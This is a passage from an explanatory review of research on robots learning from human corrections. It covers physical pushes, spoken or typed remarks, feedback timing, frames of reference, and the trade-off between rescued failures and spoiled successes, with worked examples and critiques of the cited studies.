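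The researchers then asked 148 other people to teach one of three programs. The "literal" program works as described above, and the "pragmatic" one adds two assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid. The third is a neural network trained on the recorded games to predict the weights directly from the words and the objects collected. The table gives average scores over ten rounds as a share of the highest possible score.

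| Learner | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners had an advantage because they could see their score after each round and the programs couldn't. The pragmatic program still came within two points of them. Its lead over the literal program, an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9), was larger than chance would easily explain. The network and the literal program were statistically indistinguishable.

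The network misinterpreted descriptions of bad features, which were rare in its training data. Many corrections describe bad features, so a network trained mostly on praise and on descriptions of good objects could be less accurate on complaints than it is overall.

### What to infer from the features nobody mentions

The pragmatic program treats a remark without any sentiment as positive, so "pink circles" means that pink circles are good. It also treats features the teacher doesn't mention as unimportant. After each update, it makes a second one with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the first left out, which gradually lowers those features' weights.

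This suits the game, where teachers have good reason to name the most valuable objects. In a separate test, the researchers gave the programs only descriptive remarks, drawn from the recorded remarks of many teachers. The pragmatic program scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. Every comparison used both assumptions, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

The second assumption can mislead when the teacher is naming a fault. After "I think Yellow is bad", the program lowers its estimates for pink and blue as well, although a teacher who singles out yellow may be happy with the others. The coffee robot could make a worse mistake if it already keeps well away from the laptop but tilts the cup, and its owner says "Keep it level." The owner didn't mention the laptop because there was nothing to correct. If the robot infers that the laptop doesn't matter, it may start taking a shorter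 route over the laptop, which is a collateral change.

In the theories of denial in the previous section, a listener makes the opposite inference and keeps whatever the speaker doesn't reject. The right inference depends on whether the speaker is describing what they want for the first time or correcting behaviour that is mostly acceptable.

A weaker inference is that a person who names one feature thinks changing it would help most. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to learn from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The researchers train neural networks on pairs of trajectories, each pair labelled with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first, so their system doesn't need a handwritten list of features. The networks represent trajectories and sentences as vectors in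 the same space. Adding the vector for "move farther from the stove" to a trajectory's vector therefore gives an imaginary trajectory that stays farther away.

The system learns two things from the remark. The person prefers the imaginary trajectory to the one they saw, and probably also prefers it to the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, such as "move faster". If φ is the vector for the original trajectory, ψ the vector for the remark, ψ′ the vector for another remark and r the learned reward function, the second preference has the probability:

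P(φ + ψ preferred to φ + ψ′) = exp r(φ + ψ) / (exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ + ψ′))

For example, if the learned reward is 1 higher for moving away from the stove than for moving faster, the probability that the person mentions distance rather than speed is 0.73. Training adjusts the learned reward to make the person's actual remark more probable. Speed can keep a high weight, since the remark implies only that distance was the more useful thing to change this time.

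An ordinary comparison between two trajectories doesn't record which property mattered. In *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who wants a robot to move quickly but stay away from fragile objects, and must choose between a fast trajectory close to the objects and a slow one farther away. They also point out that learning efficiently from remarks requires a model of how people choose which feature to mention.

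In Yang and colleagues' simulations, using both preferences worked better than using either alone. But the simulated users were more likely to mention a feature the more it mattered and the further it was from ideal, which is much the same as what the learning rule assumes. The simulations therefore can't show whether the model is right for real people, who may mention whatever they noticed last or find easiest to put into words.

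Errors can also arise before the system starts learning what the person wants. On new pairs of trajectories, the vector for a sentence pointed the wrong way about one time in six. A correction to stay farther from the stove could therefore produce an imaginary trajectory that doesn't.

Ten people also taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook while keeping clear of a pan. On average, they rated the system that learned from remarks 23.9% higher than one that learned from comparisons. They also spent 11.3% less time on each remark than on each comparison, even though they had to type the remarks. Eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and six found remarks convenient. The study was small, and people rated the best trajectory lower after the tenth remark than after the fifth, for reasons the researchers could only guess at.

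### The side effects of a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing it, but a push often changes more than they intend, like the drag away from the laptop in the first section. In the standard update, which Losey and colleagues derive from a model of people as roughly sensible correctors, the robot compares the trajectory it had planned, ξ_R, with the one implied by the push, ξ_H:

new weights = old weights + α × (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

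Φ stands for the features added up over a trajectory, and α controls how much the robot learns from each push. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and someone pushes the robot's arm down because it is carrying a cup too high. The push raises closeness to the table by 0.5, but it also twists the wrist and raises the tilt by 0.2. The robot adds 0.5 to the weight for closeness and 0.2 to the weight for tilt, so it now favours tilting the cup. The person will have to make another correction to undo this side effect.

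Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, and Losey and colleagues later described it in full. The robot assumes that each push is meant to correct a single feature. Ideally, it would work out for each feature how its best trajectory would change if only that feature's weight changed, then pick the feature whose predicted change best fits the push. This takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot instead picks the feature that changed the most. In the example, it adds 0.5 to the weight for closeness and leaves the weight for tilt unchanged. The researchers scale the features beforehand, because otherwise a change of units could alter which one appears to have changed most.

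In a simulation, a person correcting a robot tried to lower a cup but also tended to pull it towards their body. The person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time. When the simulated person pushed with perfect accuracy, the two methods performed equally well.

Twelve people then tried both methods on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high and at the wrong angle, and updating one feature at a time led to weights closer to the correct ones. In the other task, only the height was wrong. Updating one feature at a time protected the correct angle but was significantly worse at teaching the correct height. Participants reported undoing fewer mistakes with this method, although it didn't significantly reduce the time or force they used for corrections.

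The rule itself may explain the worse result on height. If the wrist twists more than the cup drops, the robot attributes the whole push to tilt and learns nothing about height, whereas a robot that updates everything would learn something about it. The researchers found the result surprising and didn't test this explanation.

How to interpret a push also depends on why the person stepped in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, list three assumptions behind earlier work: people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from theirs, they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary, and they trade off precision against physical effort. If someone pushes the robot's arm because they misjudged where it was going, there may have been nothing wrong with any of the features that the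 push changed.

### Using words to interpret a push

Instead of guessing from the size of each change, a robot can use what the person says while pushing. The language model in QuickLAP, the driving system from the first section, not only picks out the features that a remark concerns but also estimates how far each weight should move and how confident it is. Abi Nader and colleagues combine these estimates with the steering correction, using the following update for each feature:

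change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the steering, and μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests. The variance σ² is smaller when the language model's confidence is higher, so μ dominates at high confidence and the steering counts for more at low confidence. Λ controls how strongly the system keeps each feature's old weight. It is low for features that the remark concerns and high for the others.

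Suppose a driver steers away from a traffic cone, which raises the car's distance from the cone by 0.5 and lowers its distance from a puddle by 0.4. The table compares three ways of interpreting the steering, again with invented numbers.

| What the system uses | Settings for the cone | Settings for the puddle | Change in cone weight | Change in puddle weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | None | None | +0.50 | −0.40 |
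| Steering and "Stay away!" | Λ = 1, σ² = 1, μ = 0.3 | Λ = 1, σ² = 1, μ = 0.3 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Steering and "Stay away from cones" | Λ = 1, σ² = 0.1, μ = 1 | Λ = 100, σ² = 10, μ = 0 | +0.95 | −0.004 |

A system that learns only from the steering infers that the driver cares less about avoiding puddles. The vague remark removes most of this side effect, and the specific one removes nearly all of it. Unlike the pragmatic program in the shape game, QuickLAP barely changes the weight of an unmentioned feature, which is safer when most of the behaviour is already right.

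The researchers also tested a version that uses the language model only to select features. In a simulated driving task with one cone and one puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 for steering alone, 0.30 for this version and 0.08 for the full system, although the full system's results varied considerably. In a simulated task with a robot arm, selecting the features barely reduced the error, from 0.102 with physical corrections alone to 0.100. The full system, which also estimates how far to move the features' weights, reduced it to 0.044.

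In simulation, a version that updated the weights from the language model's output alone did about as well as the full system. It still had information from the physical correction, because the language model's input included which features had changed. The simulated remarks also matched the features closely, as in "avoid the obstacle". In a study with 15 people and a real steering wheel, participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. The full system had significantly lower error in that study than either the language-only version or learning from steering alone. Participants also ranked it above both, but didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable than learning from steering alone.

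One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the system balanced the two and avoided the wrong update that steering alone would have caused. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", but the language model could tell what was meant because there was a cone on the road and no coin. The researchers present these as individual cases and didn't measure how often the system handles contradictions correctly. The system's update also relies on the language model's confidence being reasonably accurate. If the model is confidently wrong about which feature a person meant, σ² is small and the steering can do little to correct the mistake.

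### When none of the features fits

All these methods can choose only among features the agent has. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm aside to keep coffee away from a laptop. If the robot has no suitable feature for distance to objects, it will attribute the push to the wrong feature. Robotics researchers call this *hypothesis-space misspecification*, meaning that none of the reward functions the robot can represent matches what the person wants.

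As with the coffee robot's three candidates, probabilities over the available weights can't show that the right answer is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, therefore have the robot also estimate how well its best explanations work. They write what the person wants as a cost to keep low, and model the person's choice of trajectory as:

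P(trajectory | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the trajectory) / sum of the same expression over all possible trajectories

The weights θ determine the cost of each trajectory. The number β describes how closely the person's choices follow those costs. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they nearly always choose the lowest-cost trajectory. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights.

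Suppose a person chooses one of four possible trajectories, and one set of weights gives that trajectory a cost of 1 and the other three a cost of 0. The probability of the choice is then 0.04 with β = 2 and 0.25 with β = 0, so these weights explain it worse than random choice does. A better set of weights might give the chosen trajectory a cost of 0 and the others a cost of 1. The probability with β = 2 would then be 0.71, which would favour the higher β. If every set of weights fits the choice best with β close to 0, the robot probably lacks the feature it needs.

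In that case, its belief about the weights hardly changes, so it effectively ignores the correction. It could also stop and ask, as a later section discusses. The researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make β comparable across explanations, because doubling the weights and halving β would give the same probabilities.

They illustrate the method with a robot whose model has three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, the robot identified the right weights with the highest available β. When a person demonstrated the same behaviour less precisely, it found the same weights with a lower β. A third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the three features measures. The robot then spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, with the lowest values of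 β. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) reported in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that an earlier version of the method, used for physical corrections, reduced unintended learning in an in-person study.

The method can fail when the wrong feature happens to explain the correction well. If a guest is sitting beside the laptop, a push that protects the guest's sleeve also moves the cup away from the laptop. The robot may then be confident that the push was about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to get worse as robots gain more features, because each push will have more possible explanations. The mistake would be exposed only by corrections varied enough that no single explanation fits them all.

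Words can make the relevant property quicker to identify, because the person can say "mind her sleeve". The robot still needs a way to measure distance to a sleeve before it can use the remark.

### Writing a new cost from a few corrections

OopsieRecover lets a model write the missing measurement itself. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, apply it to robots controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They leave the network unchanged and add a separate rule for each type of correction, in the following steps:

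1. **Intervention.** A person watches the robot, takes control when something goes wrong, shows it a better movement and hands control back. They also describe the correction in a sentence, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", and assign it to a type.
2. **Finding the objects.** A model that handles both images and text picks out the objects or parts that matter. The system represents most of them as sets of points in three dimensions and tracks how they move.
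3. **Proposing an explanation.** The model uses the sentence, the instruction and these movements to write a short program that calculates a cost.
4. **Testing the explanation.** The system checks the cost against every recorded intervention of the same type. If any check fails, the model revises the program and the system tests it again.
5. **Using the cost.** In a new scene, the model finds the corresponding objects. When the cost rises above a threshold, the system samples several possible movements from the original network, predicts their effects and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

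The cost has three parts:

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 in situations where the correction applies and 0 elsewhere. For the mug, it might be 1 only while the robot is putting the mug down. The correction term could then measure how far the mug tilts from upright, while the task term favours movements that still complete the task. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the gate, the robot would try to keep the mug upright even when someone asked it to pour.

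A cost passes the main test if the gate multiplied by the correction term was higher, on average, before the person took over than while they were in control. Suppose the mug tilted by 30 degrees before the takeover and 5 degrees afterwards. A cost based on tilt passes. A cost based on height above the plate fails if the person lifted the mug while straightening it. But if the person also moved more slowly than the robot had, a cost based on speed passes as well, and only the person's sentence can show that they meant to correct the tilt.

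A second test requires this score to exceed the threshold at some point before the takeover. The system sets the threshold to the lowest score in that period while the gate was open, so the test is easy to pass and mainly catches gates that never open. The low threshold also means the system may intervene on behaviour the person hadn't yet objected to, since the moment of takeover doesn't show exactly when the fault began. If the model uses up its allowed revisions, the system keeps the last version even though it failed a test.

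Bahety and colleagues report that the robot completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages across three real-world tasks, up from 35.1% for the "next-best baseline", which they don't name in that comparison. Their two real-world baselines were the original network, π0.5, and a copy of it fine-tuned on the same interventions. The increase is therefore over the stronger of the two, and may not be a before-and-after comparison of the same robot. The paper's introduction gives 5 to 8 corrections per task, but its account of the real-world tests gives 3 to 6.

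The advantage also varied with how much the scene had changed. OopsieRecover clearly beat both baselines when the robot started in the same situation as the correction, and when both the scene and the positions of the objects were new. When only the positions were new, it did not perform significantly differently from the original network. In a simulated coffee-machine task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning on at least eight corrections reached 28%.

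To test a single explanation, the researchers took one correction about hitting a coffee machine's steam handle and steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. The system detected and prevented the collision every time, but every trial included the fault, so the test can't show how often the rule would interfere with acceptable movements. The system may also have checked some explanations against only one or two interventions, because the 3 to 6 real-world corrections per task covered every type of correction.

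The cost functions depend on the positions of points that the cameras can see, so they can't directly represent contact forces or hidden physical properties. A robot could learn from a few corrections to keep a mug upright near a laptop, but if it couldn't see into the mug, it couldn't learn that its owner worries only when the mug is full.

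## Locating the moment and the movement in robot behaviour

After a robot works out that "No, careful" refers to the cup's tilt, it still has to find the moment the owner meant. The cup may have tipped a second before the owner spoke, or the owner may see that it is about to tip. OopsieRecover uses the moment the person takes control of the arm as a rough boundary. A spoken correction marks the moment less clearly because people need time to notice a fault, decide to speak and find the words.

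### Feedback that comes late or early

Researchers first addressed this delay with signals much simpler than sentences. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a method for training an agent by approval and disapproval. A trainer watches the agent and presses a button or says "yes" or "no", and the program turns each signal into a number. The agent learns to predict this number for every action it could take, and chooses the action with the highest predicted number.

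When an agent acts only once every few seconds, the trainer can judge each action before the next one. An agent that acts several times a second has moved on before anyone can respond. TAMER then divides each signal among the recent steps, according to how likely a person is to respond after each delay. If a step began *b* seconds before the signal and ended *a* seconds before it, then:

share of the step = P(*a* < delay < *b*)

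Suppose the coffee robot takes half-second steps and its owner presses a "bad" button. With invented probabilities for the delay, the blame divides like this:

| What the robot did | Time before the signal | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the laptop | 0 to 0.5 s | 0.10 |
| Tilted the cup | 0.5 to 1 s | 0.60 |
| Sped up | 1 to 1.5 s | 0.25 |
| Lifted the cup | 1.5 to 2 s | 0.05 |

Most of the blame goes to the tilt, but a quarter goes to speeding up, which the owner may not have minded. Later signals can separate the two if the robot sometimes speeds up without tilting the cup. The owner's silence can't separate them, because TAMER learns only when the trainer gives a signal. Knox and Stone designed it this way because a silent trainer may have looked away or stopped training. The block-stacking agent in an earlier section instead treated silence as approval.

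Reaction time is only part of the delay. In the block-fitting recordings that Wang and colleagues analysed, the robot sometimes planned to go to the wrong hole from the start, yet many participants let the arm nearly finish before they grabbed it. Whether and when they stepped in depended on the path the robot had taken as well as the arm's current position. The same group had previously found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. A delay distribution measured with one robot may therefore be wrong for another.

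People also give feedback early. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot used rewards to guide what it did next as well as to judge what it had done. Someone might reward a robot for turning towards the right object, hoping that it will pick the object up. A program that assumes feedback comes late would credit whatever the robot was doing a moment earlier. Thomaz and Breazeal changed their robot so that people could guide it, and its learning improved significantly on several measures. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal later proposed a way for an agent to learn from both kinds of feedback.

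In this early work the signal was a number, which can't show whether it refers to past or future behaviour. Words sometimes make this clear. "You spilled it" is about the past and "don't spill it" is about the future, but "careful" could be about either.

### Correcting between attempts

A teacher can avoid the delay by letting the robot finish and correcting it before the next attempt. In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to use such corrections. The network receives the instruction, the trajectory of each earlier attempt, and the correction that followed it. During training, an expert policy for each task shows the right action in every state the agent reaches, so the network can learn how each pair of trajectory and correction should change its behaviour. On a new task it has no expert and must rely on the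 corrections.

In one simulated environment, the agent must carry an object between rooms with closed doors. The instruction "Move green triangle to green square" doesn't specify which rooms the triangle and square are in. The researchers' program divides each task into five subgoals, such as "enter the blue room", and its correction is always the first subgoal the agent failed to complete. This rule determines both what went wrong and when. The agent completed 7% of the subgoals on new tasks without any corrections, 46% after one correction and 82% after five.

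The rule also makes the trajectory almost unnecessary, because "enter the blue room" means the same thing whatever the agent did before. A version of the network that never saw the trajectories still completed 77% of the subgoals after five corrections. When the corrections were closer to a bare "no", such as "you are in the wrong room", the agent completed only 9%. An agent needs its trajectory most for corrections like these, since it has to know which room it was in, but this network gained very little from them.

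The agent also needed to remember the earlier corrections. When it received only the latest one, it completed 63% of the subgoals after five corrections and tended to undo its progress.

In a second environment, the agent pushed a block with a gripper and received remarks such as "Move a little left" and "Move closer to the pink block". Five corrections raised the share of the distance it covered from 65% to 90%. "A little left" depends on where the block ended up, so this is a better test of whether the network connects words to its own behaviour. Co-Reyes and colleagues did not report how well the network did there without the trajectories. A program wrote all the corrections in both environments, and people may not begin with the first mistake.

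### Rewriting the last two seconds

A person watching a real robot often has to interrupt it before it finishes. OLAF, described in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), lets the person stop the robot with a button and type what it should have done. OLAF assumes that the fault lies in the last 15 steps before the stop. These take about two seconds, which the researchers give as the average reaction time.

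OLAF gives GPT-4, a language model, the numerical positions of the robot and the objects, the person's sentence, and a list of small movements, each along or around a single axis. GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the sentence, and OLAF adds it to the robot's original action at all 15 steps. The researchers then retrain the policy to imitate these altered trajectories together with the original demonstrations.

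For example, a robot meant to fetch a tin of tomato sauce drifts to the right, and the user stops it and tells it to move to its left. OLAF adds a leftward movement to the last two seconds, so the policy learns to go left from those positions. If the drift began four seconds before the stop, its first two seconds stay in the training data as actions to imitate. If the user stopped the robot early for fear of a collision, OLAF may replace actions that were fine.

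Adding the same movement to all 15 steps could also go wrong when the robot should first move left and then down. Liu and colleagues compared this with choosing a movement separately for each step in one task. Choosing separately raised the success rate only from 59.0% to 60.7% and took about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

The researchers tested OLAF on four simulated tasks. "Short" corrections name an object, as in "Move closer to the cup", and "long" ones add a direction. The baseline policy imitates the robot's own unaltered attempts. The table shows success rates in percent.

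| Training | Can | Threading | Square nut | Coffee machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates its own attempts | 73.6 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| OLAF without the person's sentence | 81.3 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| OLAF with short corrections | 82.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 57.4 |
| OLAF with long corrections | 84.6 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 63.8 |

Long corrections raised the average by 17.8 points, but more than half of that gain occurred even when the person said nothing. Once the stop had shown roughly when things went wrong, GPT-4 could often guess a better movement from the task and the positions alone. Short corrections added only two points to the gain made without words, probably because "Move closer to the cup" adds little information when the robot's task is already to grasp a cup.

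A direction stated in a long correction can make up for the model's mistakes. In one published example, GPT-4 wrongly reasoned that the handle was to the left of the gripper, but it still chose the correct movement because the user had written "move backwards".

On a real robot arm, where the person also took over and showed the robot how to recover, OLAF raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another. The baseline is weak because it also imitates the robot's mistakes. If the robot dropped an object, the baseline policy learned to drop it and then pick it up again.

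A fairer comparison is with Sirius, an earlier method that gives the moments before a takeover little weight in training. On the four simulated tasks, with physical corrections available, Sirius averaged 87.4% and a combination of Sirius and OLAF averaged 88.3%. Liu and colleagues point out that the low weight also limits how much the rewritten actions can help. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from not imitating those two seconds, regardless of what replaces them.

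### Turning a complaint into the next command

A robot can also treat a correction as the command it should have been following. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the robot's policy into two levels. Every four seconds, a high-level policy takes the recent camera images and outputs a command in words, such as "pick up the bag". A low-level policy turns the command into movements of the robot's two arms. When the user says "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", these words replace the high-level policy's command and the arms respond at once.

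The system saves the user's words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy to issue the same command when given similar images. OLAF uses a similar two-second window to identify which actions were wrong, but here the robot only has to learn which command suits the scene.

This makes early corrections usable. In one task, the robot pours nuts into a bag, and a user can tell it to adjust its angle before any nuts land on the table. There is no faulty action to find at that point, but the command is still the right one for the images from that moment.

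In three tasks with 20 trials per evaluation, spoken corrections raised success rates at each stage by 25 to 50 percentage points for packing a bag, 30 to 45 for making trail mix and 15 to 25 for cleaning a plate. After retraining, the robot kept most of the improvement when working without help, with gains of 20 to 45 points for the bag, 15 to 20 for the trail mix and 15 to 25 for the plate. It also began to correct itself, for instance by issuing the command "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp.

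The low-level policy doesn't change during this retraining, so every correction is treated as a correction to the command. Suppose the command "pick up the sponge" was correct but the arm reached too far to the right. The high-level policy can learn to give the command "move to the left" next, which may help the robot pick up the sponge, but the arm will still reach too far on the first command. Shi and colleagues found that success was far from perfect even when a person gave the commands, and concluded that further progress depends on the low-level policy.

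Corrections also helped the researchers clean up the original demonstrations. The operators described each movement aloud as they controlled the arms, pressing one foot pedal for a new instruction and another for a correction. The researchers could then drop the movements just before each correction as probable mistakes. A simpler policy without the two levels put the first item in the bag in 5 of 20 trials when they trained it on the filtered data and in 2 of 20 when they trained it on everything. There were too few trials to tell how much the filtering helped.

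### Corrections that apply from now on

Other systems only change what the robot does next, without looking for a past mistake. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022), the robot's planner looks for the path with the lowest cost. A neural network takes the person's words, an overhead image of the scene and the robot's position, and produces a map of extra costs. It also produces a mask, which marks the positions where those costs apply.

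The mask determines how long the correction lasts. If it covers the whole map, the system treats the words as a constraint and keeps it permanently, as with "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle". If the mask picks out a path, the system treats the words as a temporary goal. It suspends the original task, sends the robot to the new position and then resumes the task. An error in the mask could therefore make the system keep a temporary correction permanently or drop one that should last.

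The planner failed in 6.4% of simulated cases, usually because the direct route led to a dead end. One correction fixed 81% of these cases, and a second raised the total to 93%. In a separate test, the researchers gave the robot no coordinates for its goal, only words. It succeeded every time with changes of speed and 95% of the time with "stay away", but only 45% of the time with "left of" an object and 49% with "right of". On long routes, "left of" fell to 12%. When the scene contained two objects of the same kind, the network drew a path to each, so the words did not identify which one the person meant.

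LILAC, the system that Cui and colleagues built for people steering a robot arm with a joystick, leaves the timing to the user. A joystick has two axes but the arm can move in six ways, so the system needs a rule for translating one into the other:

movement of the arm = *B* × position of the joystick

*B* is a table of numbers, with six rows and two columns, that a neural network fills in from the latest remark and, where needed, the state of the scene. After "tilt down a little bit", pushing the joystick to the left might change the angle of the gripper instead of moving it sideways. The user then decides when to start and stop tilting. The system doesn't have to work out how much "a little bit" is, because the user can see when the book lines up with the shelf.

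Twelve people tried LILAC on desk tasks. They grasped, moved and placed objects significantly more successfully than with a version that accepted only the first instruction, or with a robot that worked alone. But the robot doesn't learn from the corrections, so it will need the same ones next time. LILAC also uses only the latest remark, so it can't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that". Some participants stayed in correction mode for most of the task, slowly steering the arm along one axis at a time.

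### Whose left?

Cui and colleagues noticed another problem during this study. When participants said "rotate" or "tilt", some meant the direction as they saw it and others meant it from the robot's point of view. Linguists and roboticists call such a point of view a *frame of reference*. A wrist that turns clockwise when seen from behind the robot turns anticlockwise for someone sitting opposite.

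A robot that interprets a correction in the wrong frame of reference can increase the error it was asked to fix. Suppose the robot is about to set a cup down three centimetres too far to its owner's right, and the owner, who is facing it, says "left a bit". The robot's left is the owner's right. Even if the robot correctly attributes the complaint to the cup's position, moving the cup three centimetres to its own left will put it six centimetres from the right place.

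Designers often settle the frame without asking the user. OLAF's language-model prompt defines "left" as a lower value on the robot's *y* axis. LILAC learned words like "tilt" from demonstrations the researchers recorded, so it follows whichever frame they had in mind. People can avoid the ambiguity by naming the frame, as in "turn your right gripper towards me", an example from Shi and colleagues. An agent could also check which interpretation makes sense. If moving the cup to the robot's left would take it off the saucer, the owner probably meant the other direction.

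Instructions can fail in the same way. Before writing one-sentence corrections for failing robots, Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that were not in their training data. When the instruction mentioned "the middle bowl", a model would take the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row on the table. Misreadings like this were the most common kind of failure.

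One annotator labelled every instruction on which a model failed at least once. This gave 73 failing instructions for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5, for a total of 133 instruction-model pairs.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | The model misreads a spatial phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | It takes the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
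| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right object but moves too far, not far enough or with the wrong force | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It completes the first part of the task and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

### One sentence with a time window

Kwon and colleagues designed CorrectVLA only for execution misalignment, where the robot already has the right object and plan, so a small push at the right time may be enough. A person watches a video of the failed attempt and writes a sentence with times in it. This removes the reaction delay, since nobody has to speak while the robot is moving.

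GPT-5 mini, a small language model, then fills in the four entries from the first section: dimension, direction, size and time window. For "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", the dimension is the vertical axis, *z*, the direction is −1 for down, the size is "more", and the window runs from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds. The model also picks a strength from a fixed range: 0.3 to 0.5 of the controller's largest step for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1.0 for "much". If it picks 0.6, the robot adds a downward push to the actions its policy chooses. The push grows from zero at one second to 0.6 of the largest step, then shrinks back to zero at two seconds, and the policy acts alone outside that window.

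The window is timed from the start of the attempt, so a correction can help only if the robot makes a similar mistake at a similar time on every attempt. When putting a black bowl in a drawer, the robot got stuck in much the same way each time, and a one-sentence correction fixed 9 of 10 failures. Recovery was lowest for closing the top drawer, where the robot failed differently each time.

The researchers tested π0.5 on the 40 simulated tasks in its training data and on the 90 new ones. On the familiar tasks, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures, raising the success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the new tasks, they recovered 33 of 328, raising it from 27.1% to 34.4%. Corrections recovered a smaller share of failures on the new tasks mainly because most of those failures were of the other three kinds. Execution misalignment caused 64 of them, across 13 instructions, and the researchers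 wrote corrections for only four of those instructions.

They also moved the base of a real robot arm, which made it miss objects it could previously pick up. They wrote one correction for each failing run, which took 40 to 80 seconds, and used it in all ten trials of the run.

| Real-robot task after the move | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, first condition with the same object | 10/30 | 30/30 |
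| Pick and place, second condition with the same object | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

In the shirt and box tasks, the robot completed at most one step and then stopped making progress. The classification of failures predicts this, since a push can't supply a missing plan. A push also can't specify a different object, such as "the other bowl", and more than 70% of the failing instructions in simulation needed a different object or plan.

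### Counting the successes that a correction breaks

A push that rescues a failing attempt may spoil one that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues express the overall effect as:

change in success rate = *p* × *ρ* − (1 − *p*) × *β*

In this formula, *p* is the robot's failure rate without the correction, *ρ* is the share of failures that the correction turns into successes, and *β* is the share of successes that it turns into failures. In the microwave task from the first section, *p* is 9/50, or 0.18, *ρ* is 5/9 and *β* is 8/41:

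0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41 = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06

The success rate falls from 82% to 76%. If the researchers had replayed the correction only after failures, as they did in their main simulation tests, it would have appeared to raise the success rate to 92%. That figure is fair if someone is there to notice each failure and start a corrected retry, but misleading if the robot will use the correction every time.

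The more reliable the robot already is, the more harm a correction can do. With 9 failures and 41 successes, a correction that recovers five failures has no net benefit if it also spoils five successes, or about 12% of them. The corrections for familiar tasks covered 12 tasks with 50 attempts each. If the robot had used them on every attempt, spoiling roughly one success in eight would have cancelled the 65 recoveries. In the microwave task, the robot lost nearly one in five successes, although some of those losses may be due to chance. The researchers didn't report how many successes were lost in the other 11 tasks.

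On the real arm, the robot did use each correction in every trial, so the results include any successes that the correction turned into failures. But there were few successes to lose, because the corrected runs had started with at most two out of ten. The result shows that one sentence can correct a robot that keeps missing in the same way, but not how the sentence would affect a robot that misses only occasionally.

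Kwon and colleagues also didn't test a plain retry without any correction. Some of the recovered failures might have turned into successes anyway.

The researchers compared the human corrections with automatic ones. GPT-5 mini was given the same videos and wrote corrections in the same format, with up to ten tries, but recovered none of the failures. They conclude that people contribute a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. That may be right, but this was a small model with a simple prompt. Recovering none is also surprising, because luck alone might have rescued a few attempts. Either the robot failed almost every time from those starting positions, or the model's corrections made matters worse.

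The researchers doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap. They cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and misjudged heights, angles and the timing of its corrections, even when it seemed to understand the task. But controlling a robot is different from watching a video and describing an error, and they didn't ask GPT-6 Astra to write corrections.

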